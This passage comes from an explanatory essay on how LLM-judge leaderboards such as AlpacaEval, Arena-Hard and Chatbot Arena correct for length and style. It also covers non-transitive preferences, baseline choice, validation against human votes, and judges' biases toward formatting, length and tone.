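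Whether the correction raises or lowers a score depends on the baseline. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested a model before and after training with direct preference optimization. The correction lowered the trained model's win rate against the earlier version from 78.7% to 63.3%, removing more than half of its lead over 50%. Against GPT-4, the correction raised the trained model's win rate from 11.2% to 12.8%. Training had probably made its answers longer, though still shorter than GPT-4's.

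Correcting for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut almost every answer to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The cut answers would lose, but the regression would attribute the losses to their length, and the correction would cancel them. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the plain win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large length coefficients, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2% and had almost no effect on models whose answers had not been cut this way.

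### Style control

Chatbot Arena has no fixed baseline, so its correction goes into the Bradley-Terry model itself. The research group that ran the site introduced it in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) and reported that the ranking changed. For each vote, the program records how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference gets its own coefficient:

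log-odds that A wins = *a* − *b* + effects of the style differences

Arena describes the length difference as having its own Arena Score, as each model does. Suppose a verbose model leads a concise one by 50 Elo points when only wins count. If their usual differences in length and formatting account for 80 points in the verbose model's favor under the fitted coefficients, it is 30 points behind after style control.

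AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each tested model, whereas style control uses one effect for all models. Using a single effect makes the correction less sensitive to one model's peculiarities, but it assumes that an extra hundred words help every model equally.

Other leaderboards have since adopted the method. The official scores for Arena-Hard 2.0 include style control, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Adjusting for length is harder to justify than adjusting for loading time, which is not part of what an answer says.

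### What the corrections assume

A regression can separate length from quality only if the two vary somewhat independently, and often they don't. Suppose one chatbot answers the question about assisted dying with an argument from each side, while another gives only one of them. The first answer is longer because it contains a second argument. If judges tend to prefer such answers, the regression attributes some of that preference to length, and the correction removes it.

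Arena's *Sentiment Control* acknowledges a similar problem with tone. It describes its analysis as observational and says that positive sentiment may go along with better answers. To separate the effects of style and quality properly, researchers would have to present the same content at different lengths or in different tones and compare the verdicts.

Equal length may also be the wrong standard. A request for a synonym calls for a much shorter answer than a request for a travel plan, and the baseline may get either length wrong. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length is unclear for many prompts. It also shows that the corrected score still depends on length. The length-controlled win rate of a version of Llama 3 8B ranged from 23% to 29% when only its length instructions changed.

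AlpacaEval's makers originally left length uncorrected because the people in their data had a similar preference for longer answers. They added a correction when developers began to exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. Assuming the regression is right, a corrected score estimates which of two answers someone would choose if both had the same length, rather than which they would choose as written. This is usually a better guide to content, but it is a prediction about answers the model never wrote.

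### When preferences run in a circle

All these scores give each model one number, which works only if the judge's preferences form an order. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 60%. The ranking then depends on the baseline. A ranks first and C last if the baseline is B, B ranks first and A last if it is C, and C ranks first and B last if it is A. A Bradley-Terry model that uses all three pairs gives A, B and C equal strengths, so it predicts a 50% win rate for every pair instead of the actual 60%.

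A judge could produce such a circle without any random error. For example, A's answer may be more accurate than B's, B's clearer than C's and C's more complete than A's, and the judge may decide each pair on the difference that stands out most. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) think that both shifting criteria and position bias can cause circles. Circles were more common on prompts where the order of the answers affected a verdict, but with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, some remained on prompts where the order affected none of the three preferences.

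Once a judge has compared every pair of answers, it is easy to count the circles from each answer's number of wins. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. In any set of three answers without a circle, exactly one answer beats both of the others. An answer with *s* wins does this in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 sets of three. Adding these up for all the answers and subtracting the total from the number of possible sets gives the number of circles. If the judge decided by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets would be circular on average.

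Researchers have measured circles on several kinds of material. Xu and colleagues compared four groups of three models on AlpacaEval prompts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions. Gupta and Kumar had judges compare summaries of the same document for coherence. Wang, Song and colleagues had judges compare sets of four answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard prompts in *TrustJudge* (2025).

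| Study | Unit counted | Share with a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Prompts, with three models each | GPT-4 Turbo 4.0–8.5%; GPT-3.5 Turbo 20.9–22.9% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Sets of three answers | GPT-4o 4.7%; Llama 4 12.2%; Gemini 2.5 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Sets of three summaries | Llama 3.1 70B 0.8%; GPT-4o mini 1.4%; Qwen 2.5 72B 2.2%; Mistral Small 3.1 4.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Sets of four answers, including contradictions between ties | Llama 3.1 70B 7.2%; GPT-4o 11.7% |

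The rates are only roughly comparable. Most of the violations that Wang and colleagues counted involve ties, for example when a judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers A to C. That can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. GPT-4 Turbo's rate also depended on how similar the three models were, and was highest, at 8.5%, when all three were about equally good. GPT-3.5 Turbo did little better than chance whichever models it compared.

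Pokharel and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that circles are common, vary between models and tasks, and become more frequent with weaker judges. But a stronger judge doesn't always have fewer circles, since Gemini 2.5 had three times GPT-4o's rate on long answers. Pokharel and colleagues also tested three models on ranking homeless households and emergency patients by need. Llama had the fewest circles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run, so a judge with fewer circles isn't necessarily more repeatable.

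A judge with a low overall rate of circular preferences can still have many on particular prompts. In Gupta and Kumar's data, each document had eight summaries and therefore 56 sets of three. Between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circular set, depending on the judge. On the worst document, Mistral Small's preferences were circular in 17 of the 56 sets, close to the maximum of 20 for eight items.

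### How much the baseline matters

Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes most of the circles. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models and found no circles in the models' overall results when the judge read each pair in both orders. The win rates still didn't fit Bradley-Terry exactly. GPT-4 Turbo won half of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry would predict that GPT-4 Turbo also beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%, a difference of about 33 Elo points.

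Discrepancies this large can reorder a leaderboard. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all the resulting rankings. On average, 61% of models had the same rank in any two rankings. Some of this reshuffling would happen even if preferences were perfectly consistent, because closely matched models swap places by chance.

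Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer models, testing 22 baselines and five judges on Arena-Hard 2.0. For each judge, they compared the ranking from each baseline with the ranking from all possible pairs. The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines because their results were one-sided. Replacing the best baseline with the worst lowered Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, by 0.13 to 0.19. With 22 models, that is 15 to 22 more pairs in the opposite order. Developers tend to take much more care over the judge than the baseline. When the rankings were compared with human rankings, the choice of baseline changed tau by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while the gap between the best and worst judges was 0.18.

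The obvious remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. To reduce the number of comparisons, Xu and colleagues propose matching a new model with opponents close to its estimated strength, as in a chess tournament. On a leaderboard of 20, the new model would need about five opponents instead of about 19. Reflection's in-house benchmark, with its six opponents, is a simpler compromise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs if a study has only two or three models. A researcher testing a new training method can use a model trained with the existing method as the baseline, since that is the comparison the researcher wants to make.

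More opponents make the ranking less dependent on any one of them, but they don't remove a circle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three score 50% in a full tournament. Adding a fourth model that behaves just like B would move A into first place, because A beats both B and the new model, and C into last, because it loses to both. The ranking would change even though the verdicts among the original three stayed the same.

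## How the scores are checked against human votes

Developers trust these rankings mainly because they resemble rankings based on human votes. Some studies count how often a judge model and a person choose the same answer from a pair. Others compare the judge's overall ranking of models with the ranking from human votes. These two methods can give very different results, because a judge that disagrees with a third of individual votes can still rank models almost exactly as people do.

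### Agreement on single pairs

The early case for language-model judges rests on a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the 80 MT-Bench questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each compared answers to at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers also drew 3,000 votes at random from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs of answers. The MT-Bench figures below are for the first question of each conversation.

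| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| MT-Bench, ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Chatbot Arena, ties left out | 87% | – | 50% |
| Chatbot Arena, ties counted | 64% | – | 33% |

The well-known figure of over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human voters excludes ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its choice when the answers swapped places. On MT-Bench, this left 859 of 1,343 comparisons, presumably the ones with a clearer winner. Agreement was about 70% when the two models had similar win rates and nearly 100% when their win rates were far apart. The set included both LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, so many of its comparisons were easy.

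GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly more than the 81% of the time they agreed with one another, but this doesn't mean it is a better judge than a person. Two people may disagree because either of them has unusual taste or makes a mistake. A judge that always chose the more popular answer would have neither problem, and could agree with a randomly chosen person up to about 89% of the time. GPT-4's score is good but below that limit.

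*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared a judge's choices with those of 288 people on a very subjective task. The judge matched the majority's choice 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. People who agree with each other 56% of the time would match the majority at most about 67% of the time, so the judge was probably only a little better than a typical participant at matching the majority.

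Agreement also varies with what people and judges are asked to assess. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human ratings of more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets. Most of these were ratings of single texts, not choices between two. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on one test of following instructions, but 0.01 on the safety of medical answers and −0.24, worse than chance, on another set of safety ratings. People agreed only weakly with one another on that last set, at 0.27. Some models refused to give a rating or offered an explanation instead, and the researchers filled these gaps with random ratings. Newer judges may do better, but high agreement about which answer is more helpful doesn't guarantee agreement about safety. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their study largely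 neglected honesty and harmlessness.

### Agreement between rankings

In the best-known ranking result, from 2024, Dubois and colleagues compared how AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena ranked the 38 models that appeared on both. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.94 with plain win rates and 0.98 after the correction for length. Such close agreement is impressive because AlpacaEval uses 805 fixed instructions, while Chatbot Arena's voters wrote their own prompts. The evidence that the correction improved the match is weaker. With only 38 models, the difference between the two correlations had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

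A correlation of 0.98 also leaves more room for error than it seems to. Two rankings of 38 models still have a correlation of 0.98 if they are identical except that one reverses the order of the best eight. The reversed ranking separates strong models from weak ones perfectly, but a developer couldn't use it to find out whether a new model is the best or the eighth best.

Researchers who evaluate search engines have the same problem. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding more systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. The paper calls it an open question whether judges can detect small but real differences among the top systems.

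A high correlation can also hide a difference in the scores themselves. A judge that marks every answer one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same mark. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items, each rated by three people. The scores of 36 judges correlated with human scores at 0.80 or higher, but only 27 of those judges also reached human-level agreement.

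### Why rankings match better than single verdicts

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) report both kinds of agreement for the same judges in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (RLHF means training models on human preferences). They collected 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes from 6,120 people on answers from 20 models, and had judges and reward models choose between the same answers. The three judges in the table used Arena-Hard's instructions, and the agreement figures exclude ties.

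| Judge or rule | Agreement with single votes | Spearman correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.7% | 0.97 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (reward model) | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Always picking the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 56.6% | 0.95 |

GPT-4o disagreed with about a third of the votes, yet its ranking of the models was almost the same as the human one. Averaging explains this. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's 60% of the time, and a judge matches each vote with a probability of 67%, whichever model won. The judge then prefers A in

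0.60 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.33 = 53.4%

of comparisons. A's lead is much smaller, but A is still ahead. Over 800 comparisons, the judge would put the two models in the right order about 97% of the time. More generally, a judge that matches votes with probability *p* multiplies every lead by 2*p* − 1, which is 0.34 here. This leaves the order unchanged.

The argument works only if the judge's mistakes don't favor particular models. In the last two rows, always picking the longer answer matched more votes than the Skywork model did, but this rule ranked the models poorly because its mistakes always favor those that write the most. Skywork's mistakes must have been spread much more evenly across models.

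A high ranking correlation therefore supports using a judge for a leaderboard, but it is poor evidence for any use that relies on single verdicts. Frick and colleagues tested this by training nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on the choices of a different reward model. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes. The copy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 1204. The copy trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 1173, about the same as the original Llama's 1178, even though Skywork had a much better ranking correlation than InternLM2. Across all nine reward models, agreement with single votes best predicted how well the trained model did, and ranking correlation had almost no predictive value. Nine reward models, one base model and one training method are a small basis for a general rule, but the result makes sense because training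 uses individual choices, not averages over models.

### More recent rankings

A newer comparison shows a weaker match between rankings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their Arena-Hard 2.0 rankings from March 2026 with Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.480 across the baselines, which means that about 26% of model pairs were in opposite orders. With o3-mini as the baseline, tau was 0.486.

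Tau usually comes out lower than Spearman's correlation, but not by enough to explain the difference from 2024. GPT-4o's 0.96 in the table above corresponds to a tau of 0.86. The choice of baseline isn't the main reason either, since the same rankings closely matched the judge's own ranking from all possible pairs, with an average tau of 0.901. The prompts may explain part of it, because Arena-Hard 2.0 covers far fewer subjects than visitors to Chatbot Arena ask about. The judges in the study by Frick and colleagues also had an easier task because they read the same answers that people had voted on.

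JudgeArena offers the most optimistic recent evidence. Lushtaku and colleagues report that open models with tuned settings match or outperform closed ones as judges on human preference data, in English and other languages. They also combine existing human votes with a judge's verdicts on a new model to estimate the Elo score it would get on Chatbot Arena, and describe the estimates as highly accurate. This approach is cheaper than collecting new votes, and its estimates still depend partly on human ones. Developers who want to predict a model's place on that leaderboard probably have no better option at this price.

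### Testing what a judge responds to

None of these comparisons reveals why a judge and a person chose the same answer. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct test, which is to edit a text and see whether the verdict changes. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the attribute being judged unchanged, and must change it when the edit changes that attribute. If *J*(*x*) is the judge's verdict on a text *x*, and *Tx* is the text after an edit *T*, the two quantities are:

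- invariance, *S* = P[*J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*)], for edits that leave the attribute unchanged
- sensitivity, *R* = P[*J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*)], for edits that change it

Neither invariance nor sensitivity is enough alone, because a judge can get perfect invariance by giving every text the same verdict and perfect sensitivity by changing its verdict after every edit. Most earlier research on judges measured only invariance, for example by swapping the order of two answers or changing their formatting.

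The attribute in this study was overclaiming, which means that a scientific statement goes further than its evidence. Suppose the evidence shows that a method may improve performance in one river basin. An edit can widen the claim to all basins, or make it more confident by saying the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Other edits changed only the formatting, tone or order of clauses. Three people labeled all 478 edited sentences without knowing which version was the original. The researchers kept the edits that the majority judged to have worked as intended, which left 246 that changed the claim and 96 that did not.

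Seven judges graded the sentences. The researchers converted the grades into verdicts, using a cutoff for each judge that kept invariance, the share of harmless edits that left the verdict unchanged, at 0.90 or higher. Invariance averaged 0.945. Sensitivity, the share of overclaiming edits that changed the verdict, averaged 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the overclaims. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least at 0.093. All seven detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that made it more confident. They detected the removal of a cautious word such as "may" least often, with a sensitivity of 0.210.

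Overclaiming is related to honesty but is not a moral value, and the study doesn't show how judges would respond if an answer gave more or less weight to autonomy or fairness. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better. A judge's grade may change in response to an edit without crossing the cutoff for a different verdict, which would make measured sensitivity too low. The researchers dropped the edits that added length because their three readers could not agree on whether the padded sentences still made the same claim, so the invariance figure may be too high.

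A language model judge can repeat its scores and still disagree with people, so repeatability is a poor substitute for validity. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found that a small judge, Llama 3 8B, gave 97.3% of answers exactly the same score three times, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with human scores.

### Predicting votes without reading the answers

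To test whether a judge that misses so much can still agree with people, Chen and colleagues built simple programs that can't understand an answer. The programs use only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting, short sequences of letters and the number of cautious words. They matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes on 2,575 pairs, where guessing would match 50%.

If we take the 81% agreement between two people as a rough ceiling, the programs got more than halfway from chance to human-level agreement. That leaves only about 14 points in which a judge's higher agreement with the votes could be evidence that it understands the answers. Chen and colleagues call this gap *validation power*. When it is close to zero, even very high agreement isn't evidence of understanding, because a program that ignores meaning does just as well.

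A judge's failure to detect an attribute can also go unnoticed if few votes depend on that attribute. Suppose 50 of 1,000 votes depend on whether an answer overclaims. A judge that can't detect overclaiming would have to guess on those 50 and get about 25 wrong, which lowers its agreement with the human votes by only 2.5 percentage points. A different choice of prompts or a slightly different treatment of ties could easily change agreement by that much. To expose the weakness, researchers would need pairs of answers that differ in overclaiming and little else.

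The 67.4% does not show that people voted for answers because they were long or tidy. Stronger models in MT-Bench may have written answers that were both better and longer, in which case length would predict the votes without causing them. Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations. Their programs also did much worse when trained on one set of labels and tested on another. GPT-4 reached 85%, far above 67.4%, so it must have responded to more than surface features.

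The votes from Chatbot Arena give less reason to trust the judges. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of them, only eight points better than always picking the longer answer. When people preferred the shorter answer, GPT-4o agreed with them 52.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.3%, barely better than chance. Both judges could therefore have high overall agreement with people while adding very little on these votes.

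### Whether matching the votes is enough

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that human votes are the target. A company that wants to build a chatbot people like needs to know which answers people choose, and may not need to know why. Dubois and colleagues take a cautious version of this position. They treat Chatbot Arena as a "silver standard" to approximate, but suspect that its voters may notice surface features more than factual accuracy.

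This is a good defense of the claim that users will prefer one model to another. A judge that predicts votes well is useful even if many votes depend on length. But its predictions have to be accurate for the intended use, and for a developer who trains on single verdicts, the relevant figure is the 68%, not the 0.96. The judge's match with human votes also needs regular checks. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* describes rising standards among Chatbot Arena's voters, and a judge tuned to older votes won't automatically follow them.

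A person's first vote may also not always be the right target for a judge to match. When participants in the 2023 MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. The participants called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanation may have revealed mistakes they had missed, or they may have deferred to a fluent argument. In the first case, a judge that matched their original votes more closely would have been worse.

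Agreement with human votes is a much weaker defense when the claim is about values. A vote records which answer someone chose but not why, and they may have chosen it only because it was clearer. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and model judges may also agree because they have the same biases. Chehbouni and colleagues add that the human ratings used to validate judges may not measure the intended attribute, since instructions to raters are often vague and definitions vary between studies.

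Researchers could use edits like those from Chen and colleagues to test what votes depend on. They could show voters two versions of an answer that differ only in an overclaim, or only in how much weight they give to personal autonomy, and see which version wins. Chen and colleagues' three readers could usually identify an overclaim when asked directly, but voters on Chatbot Arena choose whichever answer they prefer. If the difference barely affected the votes, a judge could match them closely without responding to that attribute.

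## How length, formatting and tone move the verdict

Researchers can test what a verdict depends on by editing an answer or having the judge compare two answers on one criterion at a time. Feuer and colleagues did both in September 2024, using the first version of Arena-Hard. They concluded that judges give style more weight than factual accuracy and safety, so a higher score does not show that a model is better aligned. Later research supports part of this conclusion but also shows that comparisons can rank models by accuracy surprisingly well.

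### Style and the overall verdict

Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge compared the two answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Most of the tested models were versions of Llama 3 8B with different chat training. Each model got a score for every criterion and an overall score, and the researchers measured how strongly these scores correlated across models. The figures are averages for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

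| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

In the judge's instructions, "style" meant varied vocabulary and sentence structure, creativity and a friendly tone, without needless lists or stock introductions. It did not mean headings and bold text. The judge was also told not to favor longer answers.

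A correlation of 0.999 doesn't prove that style decides the verdict, because the same judge rated the criteria and gave the overall verdict in a single reply. This invites a *halo effect*, in which someone who likes an answer overall tends to rate it highly on everything. The overall impression would then produce the style score. Feuer and colleagues examined the overlap in 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments with factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that move together. Correctness, completeness and style formed one group, with nearly equal weights of 0.80 to 0.84. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would a set of models in which those that write better also give more correct and complete answers. Correctness ratings also varied partly on their own, so the three ratings didn't simply repeat one overall impression.

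The correlations also compare whole models, and a model that is better in most ways will score higher on most criteria. Correctness was hardly neglected, with a correlation of 0.881. Most models had nearly the same safety score, presumably because technical prompts seldom offer a chance to do harm, and a criterion on which models barely differ can't explain why one beats another. The lower correlation for safety therefore doesn't show that judges tolerate dangerous answers. A more cautious conclusion is that Arena-Hard scores contain very little information about safety.

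### Damaging the answers on purpose

Researchers can avoid the halo effect by editing the answers, because they then decide what changes. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their highest-scoring Llama model, altered all of them in one of four ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact changed | 13% |
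| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude | 96% |

Adding factual errors to the answers would lower a score of 40 to about 35, shortening them would lower it to about 15, and making them sarcastic would lower it to less than 2. Feuer and colleagues interpret this to mean that the judge penalizes major errors lightly and an unusual style heavily.

The four changes differ greatly in size, however. The researchers added factual errors by changing one statement per answer. In their printed example, a long plan for a chatbot that reads spreadsheets and PDFs, one item now recommends formatting the data inconsistently, but the rest is still usable. To add sarcasm, GPT-4o mini rewrote the whole answer, with instructions to be as rude and jeering as possible and to annoy the reader. Most people would probably reject that answer too. Shortening the answers also removed some content, including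 helpful tips and code comments, so these answers deserved to lose some marks for completeness.

A fair comparison would need edits that people consider equally bad, but the researchers collected no human ratings of the edited answers. Still, the 13% shows that a judge can miss a false statement in a long reply or fail to penalize it. This is consistent with how poorly later judges have handled overclaims.

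Human voters may be even more forgiving of errors than model judges. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, took about 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each answer on properties such as clarity, politeness and the number of errors. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each property adds to an answer's chance of winning. When two answers are otherwise equal, GPT-4 Turbo prefers the one with fewer severe errors 76% of the time, and human voters prefer it 63% of the time. Minor errors made almost no difference to either. The voters also tended to favor answers that supported their own opinions and disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits.

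GPT-4 Turbo has an advantage in this comparison because it also identified the errors, so any error it missed could not count against its own choices. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the errors it had found. The true gap may therefore be smaller than the one between 76% and 63%, but the study is still useful evidence against the idea that people's choices depend on accuracy and model judges' choices on style.

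### Formatting

Feuer and colleagues left markdown out of their definition of style, but it matters a great deal. Soumik wrote pairs of answers with the same content, one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists and the other in plain prose. Other pairs contained a short answer and a version about 2.8 times as long that added no new facts. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the plain or shorter one.

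| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

If a judge never called a tie, +0.76 would mean that it chose the formatted answer 88% of the time. Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama, and a far larger effect than the order of the answers.

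Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a mistake. To check this, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o was close at 53%, while the other four judges ranged from 73% to 97%. Two people and 30 pairs are very little evidence, but the gap is wide enough that most of these judges probably favor markdown more than readers do.

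Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and from 0.68 to 0.49 with Claude. Arena-Hard's judges already reason first, so some of the effect presumably remains in its scores before style control is applied. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Converting the answers is more dependable, but it removes formatting differences that users would see.

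### Length

The judges in the table did not all prefer longer answers, contrary to a common belief. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance, but Claude clearly did not share Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for length. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. Judges can therefore recognize when an answer is longer because it contains more, even if some also reward padding.

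People do not always share a model judge's preference for longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed researchers' votes on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Length had no significant effect on the votes once the analysis accounted for citations and the amount of unique content in each answer. Two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B, strongly preferred the longer answers to the same questions, but Skywork-Critic-70B, which was trained specifically to judge answers, did not. Adding a sentence that told the judges not to favor length left at least 97% of each judge's decisions unchanged, so such an instruction is not a substitute for a statistical correction.

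The effect of padding has reversed in newer judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same bias tests on two judges from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They took pairs in which one answer was known to be better, changed something that should not affect the verdict, and counted how many verdicts changed. Like Yorke, they subtracted the changes that reruns alone would produce.

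GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five judges from 2026 penalized padding and often chose the other answer once the better one was padded. Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias, which is debatable. Both answers in these pairs were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so padding may have made it the worse of the two. The regressions behind length-controlled scores can handle the reversal because they estimate the direction of the effect from the verdicts. But a developer who pads answers to score higher with a current judge will probably score lower.

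### Tone

Tone still moves the verdicts of current judges. In another test by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote one of the two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. One frustrated rewrite of an answer to a sum about two decimals includes the phrase "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". The 2026 judges were no less sensitive to such rewrites than the 2024 judges, although the order of the answers now hardly affected their verdicts.

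The most dramatic figure comes from *typed decision models*, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Ordinary judges changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so the wording of the rewrite mattered more than the choice of judge.

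As in the sarcasm test, the edit may have changed more than the tone. The better answer was better only because it was clearer, and a lament in the middle of a calculation makes the answer less clear. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only human judgments of the same answers could separate the effect of tone from that of clarity.

Even a fairly small effect of tone would be a problem for questions about values. Suppose one chatbot writes an argument against assisted dying that expresses distress about frail patients, and another writes a calm, legalistic defence of it. If the judge marks down emotional language, the calm answer wins, and a reader of the scores could easily mistake this for a preference for autonomy.

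Citations have a similar effect. Adding invented references to the better answer made the 2026 judges less likely to choose it. Feuer and colleagues found something similar in 2024 when they added real references to a model's answers to see whether its Arena-Hard score would rise. The score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 kinds of bias and reports that even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several of them.

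### How biased verdicts can still rank models by accuracy

If judges respond so much to presentation, their rankings might have little to do with which models answer correctly. Feuer and colleagues tested this by comparing how different benchmarks ranked eight leading models. Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests that score answers against a known solution. HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with each other. Replacing Arena-Hard's questions with questions from non-technical Reddit forums, such as AskHistorians, barely changed its ranking, so the qualities the judge responded to did not depend much on the subject.

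Eight models are too few to conclude much from these correlations, since the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. The human votes also correlated only moderately with HELM (0.68), so the judge can't be the only cause of the discrepancy.

Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested the question much more directly in *Correct Looks Better*. They used five benchmarks with known answers, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They removed the options from the multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers, which gave the judge a style to respond to. On each benchmark, they ranked between 10 and 27 models, once by share of correct answers and once by the choices of a judge, a small open model called gpt-oss-20b. The judge compared two answers at a time without seeing the solution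 and chose the one it was more confident was correct. A Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into scores.

On four of the five benchmarks, the two rankings differed on the order of only 6% to 9% of model pairs. The fifth was SimpleQA, a set of factual questions of which the judge, gpt-oss-20b, answered only 4.9% correctly. Its comparisons still put 80% of model pairs in the right order, versus 62% when it marked each answer separately as right or wrong. So a weak judge can sometimes rank two models correctly using questions it mostly can't answer.

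Correcting for length and formatting hardly changed these rankings. This is surprising because in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some other basis. Yet a ranking based only on those comparisons put 84% of model pairs in the same order as accuracy did.

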